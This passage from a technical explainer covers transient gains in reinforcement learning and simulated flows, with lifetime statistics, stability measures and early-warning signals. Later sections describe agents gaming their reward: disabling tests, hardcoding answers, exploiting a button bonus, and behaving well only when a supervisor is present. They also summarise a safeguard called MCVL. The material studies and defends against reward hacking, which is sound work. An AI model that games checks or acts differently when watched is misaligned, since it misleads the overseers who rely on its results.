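The assumption of a constant rate matters even more, because some temporary states do not end at a constant rate. If the calm always ended after exactly 1,000 units, all 25 runs of 900 units would pass, and the calculation would overstate the duration more than sevenfold. Without the assumption, we can conclude only that the chance of a relapse within the first 900 units is below about 11%. Under a constant rate, one run of 22,500 units would give the same limit as the 25 short ones, but it would also detect a state that becomes more likely to end as it ages. It is probably best to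 combine many short runs with a few long ones.

A larger system has more chances to relapse. If a channel contains 12 independent patches of calm flow that each last 7,500 time units on average, the first relapse comes after 625 units on average.

When some runs do relapse, it is a mistake to average only the durations that ended. Suppose that 10 of the 25 runs relapse, after 400 units on average, and the other 15 are still calm at 900. Averaging the completed durations gives 400 units, but this leaves out the runs that lasted longest. With a constant rate, the correct estimate is the total time in the state divided by the number of relapses:

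$$\frac{10 \times 400 + 15 \times 900}{10} = 1{,}750 \text{ units}.$$

The median lifetime does not depend on when the simulations stop, as long as half the flows have decayed by then. Faisst and Eckhardt therefore reported medians for turbulence in a pipe. At a Reynolds number of 2,200, the median reached their limit of 2,000 time units, and beyond that point the method gives only a lower bound.

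### Measures of stability

Several measures from stability theory take less time than waiting for a relapse. One is the finite-time Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which a tiny error grows over a limited stretch of a run. A designer might hope that a state with a low exponent will last.

The Lyapunov exponent, which measures how chaotic a flow is, need not show how long its turbulence will last. Faisst and Eckhardt compare temporary turbulence to a particle bouncing chaotically in a box with a tiny hole. How chaotically the particle bounces does not determine how soon it finds the hole. In their simulations, raising the Reynolds number from 1,900 to 2,000 increased the exponent by only about 6%. Over the same range, the mean lifetime of a turbulent puff in a long pipe increases more than 300-fold. The exponent also fell whenever the turbulence was weak, so it could look reassuring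 during a calm spell just before the turbulence recovered. It was also slow to measure, because a reliable value required averaging over at least 10,000 time units.

A high exponent does not reveal an exploit either. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained three standard algorithms on seven simulated control tasks. On the four more complex tasks, which involved walking or running robots, all three scored well and made the motion chaotic. In one example, changing a walking robot's starting angle by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different rewards after about 50 steps. Yet a robot can walk well indefinitely without ever repeating a step exactly, while a tall simulated creature that gained speed by falling over is very stable once it lies still, even though its gain has ended. The exponent is more useful for judging luck, because a single score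 means little when tiny changes to the start produce widely different scores.

Another quick test gives the final state a small push and measures how long the system takes to recover. Menck, Heitzig and colleagues (2013), in *How basin stability complements the linear-stability paradigm*, use a simple model of a rainforest to show what this misses. Forest cover *C*, as a share of the land, changes as

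$$\frac{dC}{dt} = \begin{cases} r(1-C)\,C - xC & \text{if } C > C_{\text{crit}} \\ -xC & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Trees die at rate *x* and grow only if there is enough forest to keep the area moist. With *r* = 1 and *x* = 0.2, the forest settles at a cover of 0.8, and small losses shrink at a rate of 0.8 per unit of time. If the critical cover is 0.1, the forest can recover from a loss of almost 0.7. If a drier climate raises the critical cover to 0.75, a loss of 0.05 destroys the forest, but it recovers from smaller losses as fast as before.

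Menck and colleagues therefore proposed basin stability, which is the probability that a system returns to a given state after a random push that may be large. To estimate it, the designer draws *N* pushes at random, simulates what follows each one, and counts the number *M* after which the system returns. The estimate is *M*/*N*, and if the true probability is *S*, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{S(1-S)}{N}}.$$

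Estimating basin stability with 500 pushes gives an error of at most about 0.022, regardless of how many variables the system has, so the method is practical for large simulations. It can also reverse a ranking based on small pushes. In networks of 100 coupled chaotic oscillators, Menck's group found that more random connections improved the standard measure of small-push stability but sharply reduced basin stability.

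Basin stability depends on which pushes the designer tries, and it doesn't account for how often pushes occur. Suppose 180 of 200 realistic pushes leave a flow calm, which gives an estimate of 90% with an error of about 2 percentage points. The calm will last about 10,000 time units on average if one such push arrives every 1,000 units, but only about 100 if one arrives every 10.

The simulation must also run until it is clear where the system ends up. Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016), in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, warn that this is difficult when the system behaves chaotically for a long time before settling. They tested basin stability estimation on a driven pendulum with fractal basin boundaries. Lower numerical precision changed where some runs ended, but hardly changed the share of runs that reached each outcome. In a more extreme system, where every region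 contained starting points for several outcomes, rounding changed the estimated shares by up to 50%. They suggest repeating the estimate at lower precision and checking that the change is smaller than the sampling error.

If turbulence is temporary and nearly every path eventually becomes laminar, laminar flow has a basin stability close to 1 even when a push brings back turbulence that outlasts any test. Only returns within a time limit should count, such as a return to low drag within 500 time units. *Constrained basin stability for studying transient phenomena in dynamical systems* (van Kan, Jegminat and colleagues, 2016) develops a version of the measure that accounts for what happens during the return, including how long it takes.

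### Warning signs before a relapse

Some systems recover more slowly as they approach a tipping point, which is called critical slowing down. Their fluctuations become larger and last longer, so the variance rises and successive measurements become more alike. Ecologists have tried to use these changes as early-warning signals.

Early warning signals can be absent before a collapse and can appear when no collapse is coming. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews examples of both. In one model, a chaotic population of prey becomes less variable as predators push it towards extinction. In another, the signals appear during a smooth change with no tipping point. The review also lists sudden changes that should happen without critical slowing down, including those caused by an outside shock or a chance event inside the system, and the end of a long temporary state.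 Most episode horizon artifacts belong to that last group, because the favourable state ends while the conditions stay the same.

A signal can falsely appear to predict relapse if it is examined only in runs that relapsed. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) reports that systems that switch purely by chance are more likely to show rising variance or autocorrelation beforehand than identical systems that do not switch. This is a selection effect, because a chance switch usually follows an unusually large fluctuation. *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013) adds that large fluctuations can look the same even if no switch follows. A designer testing a signal should therefore measure it in all runs, including those that did not relapse.

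Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues made this comparison with ten beehives in northern Italy (*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, 2026). Five hives were infested with mites and collapsed, while the other five were treated and survived. Sensors recorded the temperature inside each hive every 20 minutes. The team scored each signal by the probability that it would rank a collapsing hive as more at risk than a surviving one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

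| Signal | Daily averages | Every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Rising autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Falling mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |

With five hives in each group, chance alone would typically move these scores by about 0.19, so even 0.66 is not good evidence of a useful signal. The team's simulations suggest why the signals did so poorly. A year of simulated data showed no persistent, statistically significant warning, even with ten measurements a day. In simulations lasting 10,000 days, significant warnings appeared only after about 1,600 days.

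When turbulence collapses, the visible change comes late, after the collapse has already begun. *Studying edge geometry in transiently turbulent shear flows* (2013) simulated 200 collapses and counted time backwards from the moment each flow became almost laminar. On average, the decline started about 500 time units before that moment, while the turbulence typically lasted about 1,000. *Relaminarization of turbulent puffs in pipe flow* (2025) similarly describes chaotic motion, followed by an abrupt change and then exponential decay.

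Someone who can measure the entire state may do better. In *Interpreted machine learning in fluid dynamics*, Lellep, Prexl and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on a million snapshots of a nine-variable model of turbulence to predict whether the flow would have collapsed to a laminar state 300 time units later, about five Lyapunov times. It missed about 10% of collapses and gave a false alarm about 10% of the time when none was coming. Predictions more than about 450 units ahead were unreliable.

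That error rate is high for a rare event. If 1% of the moments checked precede a collapse, then out of 10,000 moments the classifier correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 990, so only one alarm in twelve is right. Lellep's group predicted the end of turbulence, whereas a designer with a calm flow needs to predict its return. In a simulation, it is easier to run for another 300 units and see whether the flow stays calm. Such forecasts are more useful for a real machine, where a relapse might do damage.

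### Checking what an agent leaves behind

The same tests work for an agent that writes software or runs a business, if the designer saves everything the agent leaves behind. To continue the run, the designer gives the final state to a fresh agent, without the original agent's conversation, and asks for further work. A second copy of the fresh agent must also do the same work from a trusted starting point, such as code by experienced developers. Otherwise, a failure might only mean that the new task is hard.

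This test needs many follow-up tasks. If the fresh agent completes eight out of ten tasks starting from the trusted code and five out of ten starting from the first agent's code, the difference could easily be chance. If it completes 40 out of 50 and 25 out of 50, the difference probably isn't chance. The designer should also record the time and tokens used, because a capable agent may fix bad code and still pass. A failure may show only that the first agent left poor notes, which matters if someone else will take over but less if the same agent will continue.

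The original agent could also run for another month from its final state, alongside a fresh agent starting from the same state. This would be like leaving the controller on. If the original agent does well and the fresh one fails, the original agent's work depends on something only it knows. If both fail from that state but succeed from a trusted one, the problem is the state the original agent left.

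Delayed checks catch problems that take time to appear. A tester can run the program again after a month of simulated use, or let customers return goods and suppliers send their bills before counting the money. The tester also needs to check the trusted version after the same delay, since a change in an outside service could break both. Delayed checks will not reveal code that works now but is hard to change.

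An audit is quicker because the auditor looks for costs that have already built up. Suppose shop A ends with $5,000 in cash but owes $900 in refunds and $600 to suppliers. Shop B has $4,200 in cash, stock it could sell for $500, and no debts. A has $800 more cash, but after the audit A is worth $3,500 and B is worth $4,700, so B is ahead by $1,200. If the shops opened with different amounts of stock or debt, the auditor has to subtract those too. In software, an auditor might look for disabled tests, answers written directly into the code, and temporary fixes that someone must replace.

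An audit estimates the bias of the final state (defined in the second section), which is the future reward that the agent has used up or stored. It works well for cash, stock and battery charge, but badly for reputation or code quality, because their value has to be guessed. The fresh-agent test is better in those cases.

### Checking each update during training

All these tests are run after training. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes a method, MCVL, meant to keep the agent from learning the bad behaviour. It screens each new piece of experience to determine whether the agent should learn from it.

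MCVL starts from experience that contains no reward hacking. From this it learns a reward model, which predicts the reward of an action, and a value function *Q*, which predicts all future reward. When an action brings an unexpected reward, the method takes these steps:

1. Make two copies of the agent and train both for the same number of updates, one with the new experience and one without it.
2. Simulate both resulting policies for *n* steps.
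3. Score each policy with the agent's current predictions, which stay fixed during the comparison.
4. Keep the experience only if the policy that learned from it scores at least as well.

The score of a simulated run is

$$\hat G_n = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t \hat R(s_t,a_t) + \gamma^n Q(s_n,a_n),$$

where *R̂* is the reward model. In one test, an agent should push a box upwards, but a button pays a false bonus of 5 and pressing it repeatedly moves the box down. The current reward model has never seen the bonus, so it gives the button-pressing policy a low score, and MCVL discards the experience.

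Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four grid worlds and three simulated robots, with ten training runs for each. The ordinary learning algorithms hacked the reward. MCVL performed about as well on the true goal as an agent trained on the true reward. Training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long on the robots.

A simpler method, which froze the reward model after the initial training and accepted all new experience, did nearly as well as MCVL. It matched the agent trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. MCVL had a clear advantage in a task where a punishment applied only when a supervisor was present. In that task, nine of the ten runs with the frozen model did worse than the worst run trained on the true reward. In another task, a bucket made every tomato plant look watered, and MCVL avoided exploiting this only because the researchers gave it a simulator that tracked the real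 plants.

MCVL comes with a guarantee that depends on its predictions. If every score is within ε of the policy's true value, accepting a piece of experience can make the resulting policy at most 2ε worse than leaving it out. (One score may be too high by ε and the other too low by ε.) This covers one decision at a time, so small losses could still add up. With perfect simulations, the error is at most

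$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\varepsilon_R + \gamma^n \varepsilon_Q,$$

where ε_R and ε_Q are the largest errors of the reward model and the value function. With the settings for most of the grid worlds, γ = 0.95 and *n* = 30, this is 15.7ε_R + 0.21ε_Q.

None of the seven tasks involves an episode horizon artifact, and MCVL would probably miss one because it normally checks only experience with an unexpected reward. In a turbulent channel the reward formula is correct, so once the reward model has learned to predict drag, the start of a calm spell triggers no check. Even checking all experience would not be enough if the value function predicts returns as if the calm will last, as in the earlier bootstrapping example.

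Opryshko's group met a similar problem in early trials because the simulations their safeguard used for scoring were much too short. The hacking policy, which stayed put, scored higher than the honest policy, which was still crossing low-reward states on its way to better ones when the simulations ended. Longer simulations fixed this.

A designer can check the value function by comparing its prediction at the end of an episode with the reward that follows. At a discount factor of 0.999, a value function based on B's calm lasting predicts about 440 units of discounted reward over the next 1,000 time units, but the actual figure is about 63. This check needs only one longer run and applies to any agent that bootstraps at a time limit.

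### Exploit or poor durability

A drop in reward after the scoring limit shows that a gain did not last, but not why. A controller may work properly for 5,000 units until a sensor drifts, and a coding agent may plan ahead but make mistakes that build up. To call the behaviour a transient exploit, the designer also needs evidence that training favoured it because scoring ended when it did.

The best evidence comes from training the same kind of agent at several episode lengths and scoring all the finished policies on the same long test runs. If agents trained on short episodes regularly bring about the temporary state and those trained on long episodes seldom do, the short episode length is the likely cause. The comparison needs several training runs at each length, because two agents with identical settings can learn different policies. The episode-length experiment by Guastoni's group did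 not include the long test runs.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The gain fades, recurs from new starting states, and is much rarer after training with longer horizons | Transient exploit |
| A last-minute burst moves when the announced end moves | Transient exploit that uses a clock, if the real task continues |
| The gain fades and recurs, but is just as common after training with longer horizons | Poor durability |
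| The gain fades and is no more common than in uncontrolled runs | Luck |
| The gain lasts until a disturbance ends it | Poor durability under disturbance |
| The gain lasts with the controller on and disappears with it off | Lasting gain that needs control |

The conclusion in the third row is uncertain, because even the longest training horizon may be too short, or heavy discounting may make all the agents give little weight to later rewards, whatever their training horizon. If retraining is impractical, the designer can test saved copies of the agent from different stages of training. If the temporary state becomes more common as the score rises, the agent learned to produce it. This test does not show whether a longer horizon would have taught the agent something better.
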